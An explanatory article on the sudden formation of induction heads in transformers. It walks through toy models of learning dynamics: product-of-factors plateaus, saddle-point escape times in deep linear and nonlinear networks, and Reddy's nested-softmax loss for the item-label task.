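# Toy models of why induction circuits form abruptly

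## Induction heads and their sudden appearance in training

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that continues repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads while analysing small two-layer transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and showed that they work even on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

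Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, without any change to its weights. A model trains for a while with no induction heads, then within a short stretch it develops several and its error falls. Most attempts to explain this sudden change use toy models, which have so few parameters that a researcher can work out their training by hand or plot it in full.

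### Attention, logits and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, so later layers can use information from earlier ones.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one, then scores each position by how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With 100 positions and equal scores, each position gets a weight of 0.01. Raising one score by 1 leaves its weight under 0.03, while raising it by 5 brings its weight to 0.6. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages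 these vectors using the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate sets of learned parameters determine where a head attends and what it moves from there. This separation matters a good deal for the toy models.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and one of them comes next, the loss on that prediction is log 2, about 0.69 nats. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

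### How the circuit completes A B C A

In the sequence A B C A, B followed the first A, which suggests that B is the next token. A transformer predicts this using two attention heads in different layers, a previous-token head and an induction head, which together form the induction circuit.

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends almost entirely to the position just before the current one. At position 2, it adds the content of A to the residual stream of B, so the vector there carries both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A". *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) describes the added part as a buffer. It occupies directions orthogonal to those that hold the token's own content, so neither overwrites the other. In the same way, position 3 holds C with B in its buffer.

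In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the buffers. Only position 2 has A in its buffer, so it gets a high score and nearly all the attention weight. The A at position 1 scores low because each key carries the previous token, not the token at that position. After this matching step, the head does the copying step by adding the content of position 2, B, to the residual stream at position 4, where the output layer turns it into a higher logit for B.

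A single layer cannot do this in the ordinary way. An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and before any attention, the vector at position 2 contains nothing about A.

Trained networks fit this description fairly well, though not perfectly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it on two-layer transformers in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He replaced the attention scores of the previous-token head with exact attention to the previous position, which avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple exact-matching rule avoided about 65% of the increase, and allowing it to match on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. Networks can also produce the same behavior in at least one other way. In the language model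 GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of heads that look up the position number of the earlier A and move one place forward. The toy models cover only the mechanism that uses the previous-token head.

Toy models usually reduce the induction circuit to three numbers, which are the strengths of previous-token attention (p), matching (m), and copying to the output (c). If p is zero, the buffers hold a mix of all earlier tokens, so there is little to match. If m is zero, the induction head spreads its attention evenly. If c is zero, nothing the head finds affects the prediction.

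### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the definition would work in models too large to reverse-engineer. Under this definition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output increases that token's logit. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th.

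The gain from context was under 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion training tokens and reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion. At 0.4 nats, the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in a text as early on. The gain stayed near that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump there, its only departure from a smooth decline. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

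The changes in predictions on individual tokens also fit a rule that copies whatever followed a token's earlier occurrence. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", which came after two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues came closer to showing a cause by changing the architecture so that each head blends the key of the current position with the key of the previous one, in a learned proportion. With this "smeared key", a model has to learn very little to do the work of a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The need to learn a previous-token step therefore seems to explain at least part of the delay.

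These numbers warrant some caution. All models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the fact that they changed in the same window is weaker evidence than it looks. The team saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, at doubling intervals, too few to show the shape of the curve inside the window clearly. The small models, with 200 snapshots each, are better evidence for abruptness, but their change began while the learning rate was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. In large models, other heads that depend on earlier heads may form at the same moment and contribute to the change. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later measurements of the window that range from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

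The sudden appearance of induction heads shows up as a bump in the loss, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it. Some other sudden gains in AI performance are artifacts of such scoring. If a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, a steady improvement in the underlying probabilities can look like a leap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument at some length.

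### Plateaus, saddle points and gradient flow

Gradient descent, the method that trains these networks, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is also a smooth function of the weights. It is therefore puzzling that the loss hardly changes for a long time, a stretch known as a plateau, and then drops suddenly.

Theorists usually study training with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights and L is the loss. Time t is continuous, and with a small learning rate η, one unit of time corresponds to about 1/η updates. Gradient flow leaves out the noise from training on random batches, but it makes exact calculation possible.

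The standard source of a plateau is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction still lowers the loss. Training near a saddle point is like a marble moving through thick honey on a surface shaped like a mountain pass. The honey removes all momentum, so the marble's speed depends only on the slope beneath it. At the exact middle of the pass, the slope is zero and the marble stays still. If it starts slightly downhill from there, it creeps at first, then speeds up as the slope steepens.

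A short calculation shows how unevenly the loss falls. Let x be the distance from the middle along the downhill direction, and let the loss fall as −x²/2. Gradient flow gives dx/dt = x, so x grows exponentially. Starting from x = 0.001, the marble needs 6.9 units of time to reach x = 1. It spends the first 4.6 units getting to x = 0.1, where only 1% of the drop in loss has happened. The other 99% takes 2.3 units. The loss curve looks like a plateau with a cliff at the end, even though x grows by the same percentage in every unit of time. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves a general version for a model of attention that starts from weights of size ε. Near the saddle point, a simple linear system approximates the training for a time proportional to log(1/ε), while the most unstable direction gradually comes to dominate. The starting point need not be an exact saddle, because training also moves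 away slowly from a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero.

Some networks pass several saddle points in succession, plateauing at each. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that formal results on this pattern cover restricted cases, such as linear networks and two-layer networks on particular data, and that no proof covers the whole training of deeper networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a framework that also covers attention-based networks. However, Barez and colleagues say the link between saddle points and the specialization of attention heads is not yet fully established for realistic transformers.

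### The item-label task

Such ideas are hard to test on ordinary text, because a model learns many other things from it at the same time. Most toy models of the induction circuit therefore use an artificial task. The input is a list of items, each followed by its label, and then a query item that matches one on the list. The network has to give the query's label. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the answer is 0.

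The induction circuit labels a query item by using the item-label pairs earlier in the sequence. The previous-token head writes each item into the buffer of its label, and the induction head matches the query against these buffers and copies the corresponding label to the output. If the labels change at random from one sequence to the next, memorizing which item has which label does not help.

Versions of the task differ in ways that affect the training curve. Reddy adapted the task from a 2022 experiment by Chan and colleagues, replacing its images of handwritten characters with random vectors. Each of Reddy's lists has eight pairs, with labels from a set of 32. In some sequences the items keep fixed labels throughout training, so the network can also succeed by memorizing, and the two solutions compete. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction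 head?*, kept the handwritten characters but used only two pairs, with random labels from a set of five. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, made both items and labels random vectors and scored the network by squared error, which makes its gradient flow easier to analyze.

All of these networks learn something before the induction circuit forms. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, random guessing among five labels would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50%, with a loss of log 2, because it had learned to choose at random between the two labels in its context. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, which Singh and colleagues suggest may indicate a saddle point, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%. Reddy saw the same pattern with more labels, where accuracy climbed slowly from 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8 and then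 jumped. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports similar partial solutions in other tasks, including multi-digit addition, where a network gets the final carry digit right while it still fails on the harder digits.

The item-label task still differs greatly from language modeling. It scores the network on one prediction per sequence, and that prediction nearly always requires the induction circuit. In real text, only some tokens repeat an earlier pattern, which is presumably why the circuit's formation causes a sharp drop in loss on the item-label task but only a small bump in a language model's loss curve.

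### What an explanation has to predict

A good account should match the shape of the loss curve, including the height of the plateau and the steepness of the drop. The height is easy to check in the item-label task, because we can calculate in advance the loss of a network that guesses among the labels in its context.

A toy model should predict the order in which the parts of the induction circuit form. Reddy found that attention from the query to labels in general grew during the slow phase, while previous-token attention and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump. Because these two rise almost together on a plot, a theory is needed to determine which part must form first. Muşat and colleagues derive a fixed sequence for their reduced network, which researchers can look for in larger networks.

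An explanation should also account for how the emergence time, meaning the amount of training before the circuit forms, varies with the length of the context, the data and the starting weights. Theoretical work gives this time in gradient-flow time, while experiments count updates or tokens. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens per update, so a change of settings can make the circuit form earlier by one measure and later by another.

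The shape of the loss curve alone is a weak test of these toy models, because almost any model that starts near a saddle point produces a long flat stretch and then a steep fall. The models differ much more in the order and timing of changes they predict, so measuring these can rule some of them out.

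## Why learning several parts at once produces a plateau and a drop

An induction circuit lowers the loss only when previous-token attention, matching and copying all work. Improving one part while the others are weak lowers the loss by almost nothing, so gradient descent barely changes that part.

The simplest explanation of the plateau assumes that performance depends on the product of the parts' strengths. The gradient on each part is then proportional to the product of all the others. When every part is weak, every gradient is tiny and training makes little progress. As one part improves, the others improve faster, which in turn speeds up the first. Singh and colleagues credit Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) with the idea that sudden drops in loss often come from several interacting components, and they adapt it to the induction circuit.

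### One, two and three factors

Take N numbers, or factors, and train them so that their product P reaches a target of 1. The loss is (1 − P)²/2. Under gradient flow, each factor grows at a rate equal to the remaining error, 1 − P, times the product of the other factors. If all the factors start at the same value x, they stay equal, and a single equation describes them:

dx/dt = (1 − x^N) · x^(N−1)

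With one factor, the equation is dx/dt = 1 − x. The factor moves fastest at the start and slows as it nears the target, so the loss falls exponentially, with no plateau. From x = 0.01, the factor reaches one half after ln(0.99/0.5), or about 0.7 units of time.

With two factors, dx/dt = x(1 − x²). Early on, x² is negligible and the equation is close to dx/dt = x, so x grows exponentially, like the marble's distance from the middle of the mountain pass. The product u = x² follows du/dt = 2u(1 − u), whose solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. The product reaches one half at time ½ ln((1 − u₀)/u₀), where u₀ is its starting value. If both factors start at 0.01, u₀ is 0.0001 and the time is 4.6. When the factors start at any small value x₀, the time is very nearly ln(1/x₀).

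With three factors, dx/dt = x²(1 − x³), which is close to dx/dt = x² at first. The percentage growth rate is now also small early on, because it is about x. The early solution is x = x₀/(1 − x₀t). Starting from 0.01, a factor takes 50 units of time to double to 0.02, then 25 to reach 0.04 and 12.5 to reach 0.08. This formula goes to infinity at t = 1/x₀, which is 100 here. In the full equation, growth levels off as the product nears 1, and the product passes one half at about t = 99.

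The table gives the time at which the product reaches one half.

| Starting value of each factor | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 999 |

Making the starting values ten times smaller adds 2.3 units of time to the wait before the drop when there are two factors, but makes the wait about ten times longer when there are three. These are units of gradient-flow time, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a wait of 99 units takes about 99,000 updates.

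The duration of the drop hardly depends on the number of factors. With one, two or three factors, the product takes between 2.0 and 2.2 units of time to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. With three factors starting at 0.01, it doesn't reach 0.1 until t = 98, so on a plot of the whole run the climb fills about 2% of the horizontal axis and looks like a step, although every factor changes continuously.

### The same equations in deep linear networks

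Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out this mathematics for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), before the transformer existed. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix. A stack of such layers can compute only what a single layer could, since a product of matrices is another matrix. Training is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

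Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and desired outputs into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, with a strength s. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the modes don't interfere, and a network with one hidden layer needs only two numbers per mode: a for the weights into the hidden layer and b for the weights out of it. With τ as the inverse of the learning rate, they obey

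τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

For s = 1 and τ = 1, this is the two-factor model. With more layers, each mode becomes a longer product. The time to learn a mode also depends on the data and is proportional to 1/s. A network therefore learns strong input-output relationships first, each along its own S-curve.

The formula assumes specially aligned initial weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it roughly matched simulations of linear networks with small random initial weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

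Depth alone does not cause a long delay. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate for each depth. The number of training iterations needed levelled off as they added layers. In their analysis, the extra delay from depth is inversely proportional to the starting strength of the product of all the layers, so a deep network that starts with a sizeable product has little extra delay.

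### Three vectors instead of three numbers

The parts of a transformer are matrices and vectors, which have to point in the right direction as well as reach the right size. Singh and colleagues therefore use a toy model with three vectors, **a**, **b** and **c**, and the loss

L = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The sum runs over every combination of entries i, j and k, and the stars mark the target vectors. In the simulation, the loss plateaus and then drops.

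Holding **c** at its target removes one part from the problem. The factor c*ₖ then appears in both terms inside the bracket, so it comes out of the sum, leaving

L = ½ |**c***|² Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ − aᵢ bⱼ)²

This is the loss for two vectors, multiplied by a constant that only changes the speed of training. In the simulation, the drop came sooner but was still abrupt. When Singh and colleagues held **b** and **c** at their targets, the loss fell exponentially from the start. With plain numbers starting at 0.01, fixing one and then two of them at their targets cut the time to reach one half from 99 to 4.6 and then to 0.7. Singh and colleagues later applied this method, which they call clamping, to a real transformer.

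The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues, which supplied most of the previous-token step in advance, fits this pattern.

Near zero, the loss is flatter with three parts than with two. With two numbers, the loss is approximately ½ − ab, so a small step of size ε in a good direction lowers it in proportion to ε². With three, it is approximately ½ − abc, and the same step lowers it only in proportion to ε³. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three of their vectors are zero is a saddle point where every second derivative is zero, so the usual curvature test cannot detect it. With two vectors, the test works. The saddle with downward curvature produces the logarithmic wait, and the flatter one produces the wait proportional to 1/x₀.

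The three-vector model also shows that measurements of a single part are easy to misread. Singh and colleagues tracked two measures of **a** during ordinary training: how closely it pointed towards its target, and the loss when they inserted the correct **b** and **c** at each stage. Both changed suddenly, even though **a** learns smoothly when **b** and **c** are correct throughout training. A sudden change in one part of a network may therefore come entirely from its dependence on the other parts.

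### When the plateau disappears

Vectors that start at random add an early stage that the model with equal numbers lacks. With two learned vectors **a** and **b**, gradient flow gives

d**a**/dt = **a***(**b***·**b**) − **a**|**b**|²

and a matching equation for **b**. The first term pulls **a** towards its target, with a force proportional to how well **b** already points towards its own. The second term shrinks **a**. In 100 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given target, so shrinking dominates at first. The loss falls a little as the useless components die away, then sits on a plateau while the small correct components grow, and finally drops.

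The training curve on the item-label task has a similar shape, but its early improvement has a different cause. The model learns to guess among the labels in the context, which partly solves the task.

The plateau also depends on the rank of the target. A pair of vectors can produce only a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Adding the matrices from several pairs can give a higher rank. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a target of full rank, the plateau vanishes under plain gradient descent, and the loss falls exponentially before following a slower power law. Together, a hundred random pairs already cover every direction, so each pair gets a useful gradient from the beginning. The pairs also reach their targets at different times, which makes any drop more gradual.

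The induction circuit's matching step has to work for every token. A matrix that matches each token only with itself has high rank, so a rank-one target may be a poor model of it.

The optimizer and the loss also matter. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the plateau came back for full-rank targets in every example tried, but these were a handful of runs with no statistics. With cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use, a rank-two target produced two plateaus.

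One version of the model resembles attention more closely. It uses four matrices in two pairs, one for where a head attends and one for what it moves. The gradient on each pair includes a factor that measures how well the other pair matches its target. At a random start, one pair's factor can be negative, which pushes the other pair away from its target until both factors have the same sign. Simulations with rank-two matrices show a plateau and then a sudden drop. This shows that four multiplied matrices can produce a plateau, but not that an attention head does, because this version leaves out the softmax and its loss measures distance to a chosen target head rather than prediction quality.

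Finally, the network has to start near a saddle point. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied how this depends on network width and the size of the random starting weights in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. If the weights are large enough, a wide network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle point, and the plateaus disappear. If they are small enough, it starts near a saddle point, and the plateaus get longer with width. At the boundary between these cases, plateaus remain, but their length stays roughly constant as width grows.

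### How depth sets the waiting time

The worked example has equal factors, whereas real networks start with random matrices. Jacot and colleagues show that the same two laws also hold in deep linear networks. When they multiply all the starting weights by a small number α, a network with two weight matrices leaves the saddle point at zero after a time proportional to log(1/α). With L > 2 matrices, the time is proportional to 1/α^(L−2). For three matrices, it is therefore proportional to 1/α, as in the model with three numbers.

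Their theorem covers only the first escape, and for networks with more than three weight matrices they prove only that it holds with probability at least one half. They conjecture that the network then moves from one saddle point to the next, with the rank of its overall matrix rising along the way. In one experiment, a network with four weight matrices passed through three plateaus as it learned a target of rank three.

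Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the two laws to networks with smooth nonlinear activation functions. They also change what counts as depth. Suppose that the first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the rest start at ordinary size. The number of small layers, r, then sets the form of the escape time, and the total number of layers affects only a constant multiplier:

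- for r = 1, the time is proportional to 1/Γ and does not grow as ε shrinks
- for r = 2, it is proportional to log(1/ε)/Γ
- for r of 3 or more, it is proportional to 1/(Γ ε^(r−2))

Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the input. It is the length of the average, over the data, of each input vector multiplied by its target value. It plays the same role as Saxe and colleagues' mode strength s.

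The reasoning follows the product model. Near the saddle point, a smooth activation function is almost a straight line, so the network behaves almost like a linear one. The small layers grow together at a rate proportional to Γx^(r−1), while the other layers hardly move. Most of the proof shows that the nonlinear corrections stay small until the network escapes the saddle point.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they set the unknown multiplier using the smallest ε, and the formula's predictions for the other values of ε closely matched the measured escape times. They also tested it on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a single MNIST measurement to set the multiplier and predict the remaining times on both. The predictions remained accurate under ordinary gradient descent with finite steps and under training on random batches.

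Γ depends on how the signals in the data combine. Two features of the target can each correlate strongly with the input and still nearly cancel in the average, which makes the plateau longer. In one comparison, predictions based on Γ were off by about 0.8%, while predictions based on the sum of the features' separate strengths were off by 49%.

These tests are good evidence for the scaling laws in fully connected networks with a single output. However, Rawal and DeWeese did not study attention, and their theory needs Γ to be greater than zero, which is a problem for the induction circuit. On the item-label task, a network that guesses evenly among the labels in its context has already used the information each label gives on its own. The remaining error depends on which item equals the query. Because that is random, the error has no average correlation with any single token, so Γ for the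 remaining error is zero. The network's first escape leads to this guessing, and the plateau relevant to the induction circuit comes afterwards, at a point that neither theorem covers.

### Order, timing and the number of parts

The product model explains the S-shape well without assuming a special event at the moment of the drop. It also accounts for the effect of supplying one part in advance. It explains much less about the order in which the parts form, and a conservation law shows why.

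Saxe and colleagues point out that the difference between the squares of any two factors stays constant under gradient flow. Every square grows at the same rate, 2P(1 − P). A factor that starts ahead therefore stays ahead, but its lead soon becomes negligible. If one factor starts at 0.1 and the other two start at 0.01, the wait falls from 99 to about 29, yet the three values differ by less than 1% by the end of training. If we call the factors p, m and c, for previous-token attention, matching and copying, we can swap the labels without changing anything, so any order among the factors has to come from their starting values.

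The predicted wait also depends on what we count as a part. Three factors that start at 0.01 have a product of one millionth, which takes 99 units of time to reach one half. If each part is itself a product of two matrices, as matching is a product of query and key matrices, six factors starting at 0.1 might be a better description. Their product also starts at one millionth but takes about 2,500 units to reach one half. The model has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, and the loss curve would have a long plateau and a sharp drop in both cases.

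The product model represents the data only through the strength of the signal, s or Γ. It doesn't specify how that strength changes with context length, the number of possible tokens or the frequency of repeated patterns, so it can't predict when the circuit will form on a given dataset. A transformer also doesn't multiply p, m and c directly. Previous-token attention and matching each act through a softmax, while copying acts on the output, so the three aren't interchangeable as they are in the product.

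## A three-parameter model with nested softmaxes

Reddy proposed a formula that, unlike the product model, gives previous-token attention (p), matching (m) and copying (c) different roles. p acts through one softmax, m multiplies the output of that softmax inside a second, and c multiplies the output of the second inside a third. Gradient descent starting from zero learns c first, m second and p last.

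Reddy reached the formula by simplifying a trained transformer in stages, checking at each stage that the sudden jump in accuracy survived.

### The network and its progress measures

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each. A small three-layer classifier turns the vector at the query's position into probabilities for the 32 labels. Each sequence of eight pairs starts at a random position, which favors rules about relative position such as "attend to the token before this one". To study the jump, Reddy included many training sequences that paired new items with random labels, so memorizing old pairs did not help on those sequences.

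Reddy tracked four quantities during training, averaging each over 1,000 test sequences:

- the first layer's attention from each token to the one before it
- the second layer's attention from the query to the correct label
- the second layer's total attention from the query to all the labels in the context
- the probability that the network predicts a label that is in the context, whether or not it is the correct one

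The first two rose only at the jump, while the other two rose during the slow phase before it, when the network was learning to guess among the context's labels. The first layer still spread its attention almost evenly at that stage, since guessing requires no matching. When Reddy aligned the six training runs at the moment each passed 50% accuracy, their curves were nearly the same.

### Is attention to labels necessary?

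Two things improve before the jump, and either might help cause it. To find out, Reddy built a smaller model with formulas in place of the two attention heads. Each token's buffer starts empty, and three adjustable numbers control attention. The first, p, raises the first layer's score for the previous token. The second, m, multiplies the match between the query's content and another token's buffer. The third raises the second layer's score for every label relative to every item. An ordinary trained classifier still performs the function of c.

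This model reproduced the four curves, including the jump, although the jump came sooner, after a shorter slow phase. Reddy then fixed the third parameter at zero, so that the query could no longer attend more to labels than to items. Previous-token attention and attention to the correct label rose just as before. Growing attention to labels in general is therefore not needed for the jump.

Removing that number leaves only p, m and the classifier. These were enough to reproduce how the data affect whether the full network memorizes pairs or reads them from the context. For example, the network relies more on the context when there are more kinds of item to memorize or when the query's item appears several times in the context.

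Attention to labels matters more in a harder task. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used a similar network but gave it three different assignments of labels to items. The query item did not have to appear in the context, so the network had to work out which assignment applied. Accuracy paused at 30–40% and again at about 75% before reaching 100%. During the second pause, the first layer attended from the query to the context's labels without linking them to their items. The labels alone still help, because the network can sometimes rule out an assignment that would give the query a label that already belongs to a different item in the context. When there was only one assignment and the query item always appeared in the context, the network formed the ordinary induction head.

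### Building the reduced loss

Reddy's last step was to replace the classifier with a single number, c, and write the loss as an explicit function of p, m and c. With N pairs in the context and L possible labels, it is

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

where

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = c e^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = m e^p/(e^p + N)

The last line describes the first attention layer. The fraction e^p/(e^p + N) is the weight that a label's position gives to the item just before it. The softmax also gives some weight to the other tokens the position can attend to. The number of these tokens ranges from 1 for the first label to 15 for the eighth, so Reddy used the average, N. Multiplying the fraction by m gives y, the correct label's score in the second layer.

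The second layer applies a softmax over 2N + 1 tokens. The correct label has a score of y and every other token has a score of zero, so the correct label gets a weight of e^y/(e^y + 2N) and each other token gets 1/(e^y + 2N). The model multiplies a label's weight by c to get its logit. Labels that are absent from the context get a logit of zero.

The output softmax therefore compares three groups: the correct label, the N − 1 other labels in the context, and the L − N absent labels. The correct label's logit is higher than those of the second group by z and those of the third by z′. Putting these gaps into the usual loss formula gives the first line.

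### Eight pairs and 32 labels

For N = 8 and L = 32, the loss is log(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′)). When p, m and c are all zero, every label has the same logit and the loss is log 32, or about 3.47.

At this point, the loss has a nonzero slope only in c. Untrained attention is uniform, so each label in the context gets 1/17 of the weight. Raising c therefore raises the logits of these eight labels above those of the 24 absent ones, which lowers the loss at a rate of (24/32) × (1/17), or about 0.044 per unit of c. If m and p stayed at zero, the loss would be log(8 + 24e^(−c/17)). As c grew, this would only approach log 8, or about 2.08, which is the loss from guessing evenly among the context's labels, because the eight labels would still have equal logits.

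The loss has zero slope in m at the start, because m only changes where the second layer attends, which doesn't affect the output while c is zero. Once c is slightly positive, raising m lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.0060c, even if p hasn't grown. This is because the first layer's uniform attention gives the previous token 1/9 of its weight, so the correct label's buffer already contains a little of the right item.

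Previous-token attention can't develop until the other two parameters have grown. A stronger trace in the buffer is useful only if the second layer reads the buffer and the output uses the result. Near the start, raising p lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.0054 × c × m.

Under gradient flow, c therefore grows in proportion to t at first. The growth rate of m is proportional to c, so m grows as t². The growth rate of p is proportional to cm, so p grows as t⁴. The table gives approximate values from a numerical solution that starts with all three parameters at zero.

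| Gradient-flow time | c | m | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 3.42 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 3.37 |
| 75 | 3.4 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 3.30 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 1.55 | 1.0 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | below 0.5 |

The loss falls by about 0.3 in the first 90 units of time and by more than 2.5 in the next 10. Unlike in the product model, the parameters move even if they all start at exactly zero, because a softmax with equal scores still gives every input some weight.

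The softmaxes also make the drop in the loss steep, and Reddy describes it as a cliff. The correct label gets 6% of the second layer's attention when y is 0, 15% when y is 1, 56% when y is 3 and 90% when y is 5. While p is zero, m must reach 27 for y to reach 3. When the first layer attends almost entirely to the previous token, an m of about 3 is enough. Growth in p therefore makes m up to nine times as effective, at the same time as m is growing faster.

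In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) also traced the long wait before sudden improvements on multi-step tasks to the softmax in attention. They found that remedies for this problem reduced the number of training steps needed and also improved training on language modeling.

### Comparing the reduced loss with real training curves

The numerical solution never settles at log 8. The steep fall begins when the loss is still about 3.2, because a moderate c already gives m a useful slope. The reduced loss explains why guessing among the context's labels comes first, but not why Singh and colleagues' transformer stayed at the level of that guess for a long time. Something the formula leaves out, such as the need for whole matrices to line up, probably prolongs that stage in real networks.

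The apparent order of learning also depends on what a researcher measures. In the table, m is always ahead of p, but the attention weights at time 90 suggest the reverse. Previous-token attention has risen from 11% to 25%, while attention to the correct label has only risen from 6% to about 8%. The second weight depends on both m and p, so it can lag even though m has a head start. A researcher who tracks only attention patterns could therefore conclude that the previous-token head forms first, even though matching was ahead. The joint rise in Reddy's full network fits the formula but doesn't test the order of m and p.

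Muşat and colleagues later proved an order for three parameters that correspond to Reddy's. Reddy chose the three numbers by hand to describe the circuit, rather than deriving them from a transformer's weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the choice was a good one. It proves that, under certain symmetry assumptions about the data and the network, 28 numbers can describe the attention scores and output map of a two-layer transformer throughout training, provided that its weights start in the right form. In the paper's experiments, nearly all the learning involved four of these numbers. Three are equivalent to p, m and c, and the fourth stores memorized pairs of tokens. When the researchers allowed only these four to change at every step, the network learned in much the same way as the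 unrestricted one.

### When every label is in the context

If L equals N, every possible label appears in every context, so guessing among the labels in the context is no better than guessing at random. To test whether the slow phase helps the circuit form, Reddy trained the smaller model, with its ordinary classifier, in this case, using contexts that contained all eight possible labels. Two of the six runs found the in-context solution, while the other four improved slowly and settled in a worse minimum.

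The formula accounts for both outcomes. With L equal to N, the group of absent labels disappears, leaving

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z))

When m is zero, z is zero whatever the value of c, so the loss no longer has a slope in c at the starting point, which is now a saddle point. For N = 8, the loss near it is about log 8 − 0.0057cm, so it falls if c and m are both positive or both negative.

When both are positive, the network develops the induction circuit, attending to the correct label and raising the logit of whatever it attends to. When both are negative, it attends to everything except the correct label and lowers the logits of the labels it attends to, a kind of process of elimination. This works badly because the attention is spread over 16 tokens. The loss is about 0.05 with c at 5 and all the attention on the correct label, but about 1.8 with c at −5 and none on the correct label.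 Making c more negative reduces the loss only slowly, since each unit of c changes the gap between logits by only 1/16.

Reddy ran gradient descent on the formula from two points near zero, and only one run found the induction circuit. That run still took much longer than with L = 32, because the slope near the starting point is so shallow.

Reddy then trained the full transformer with several values of N and L. The transformer reliably found the in-context solution when L was greater than N, but not when they were equal, as the formula predicts.

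Six runs of the smaller model are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures are informative because the formula explains them. A loss chosen only to produce a plateau and a drop would not have predicted trouble at L = N. The formula also implies that the trouble should ease gradually as L rises above N. The initial slope in c is −(L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), so with eight pairs and nine labels it would be about −0.0065, roughly a seventh of its value with 32 labels.

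### An intrinsic curriculum

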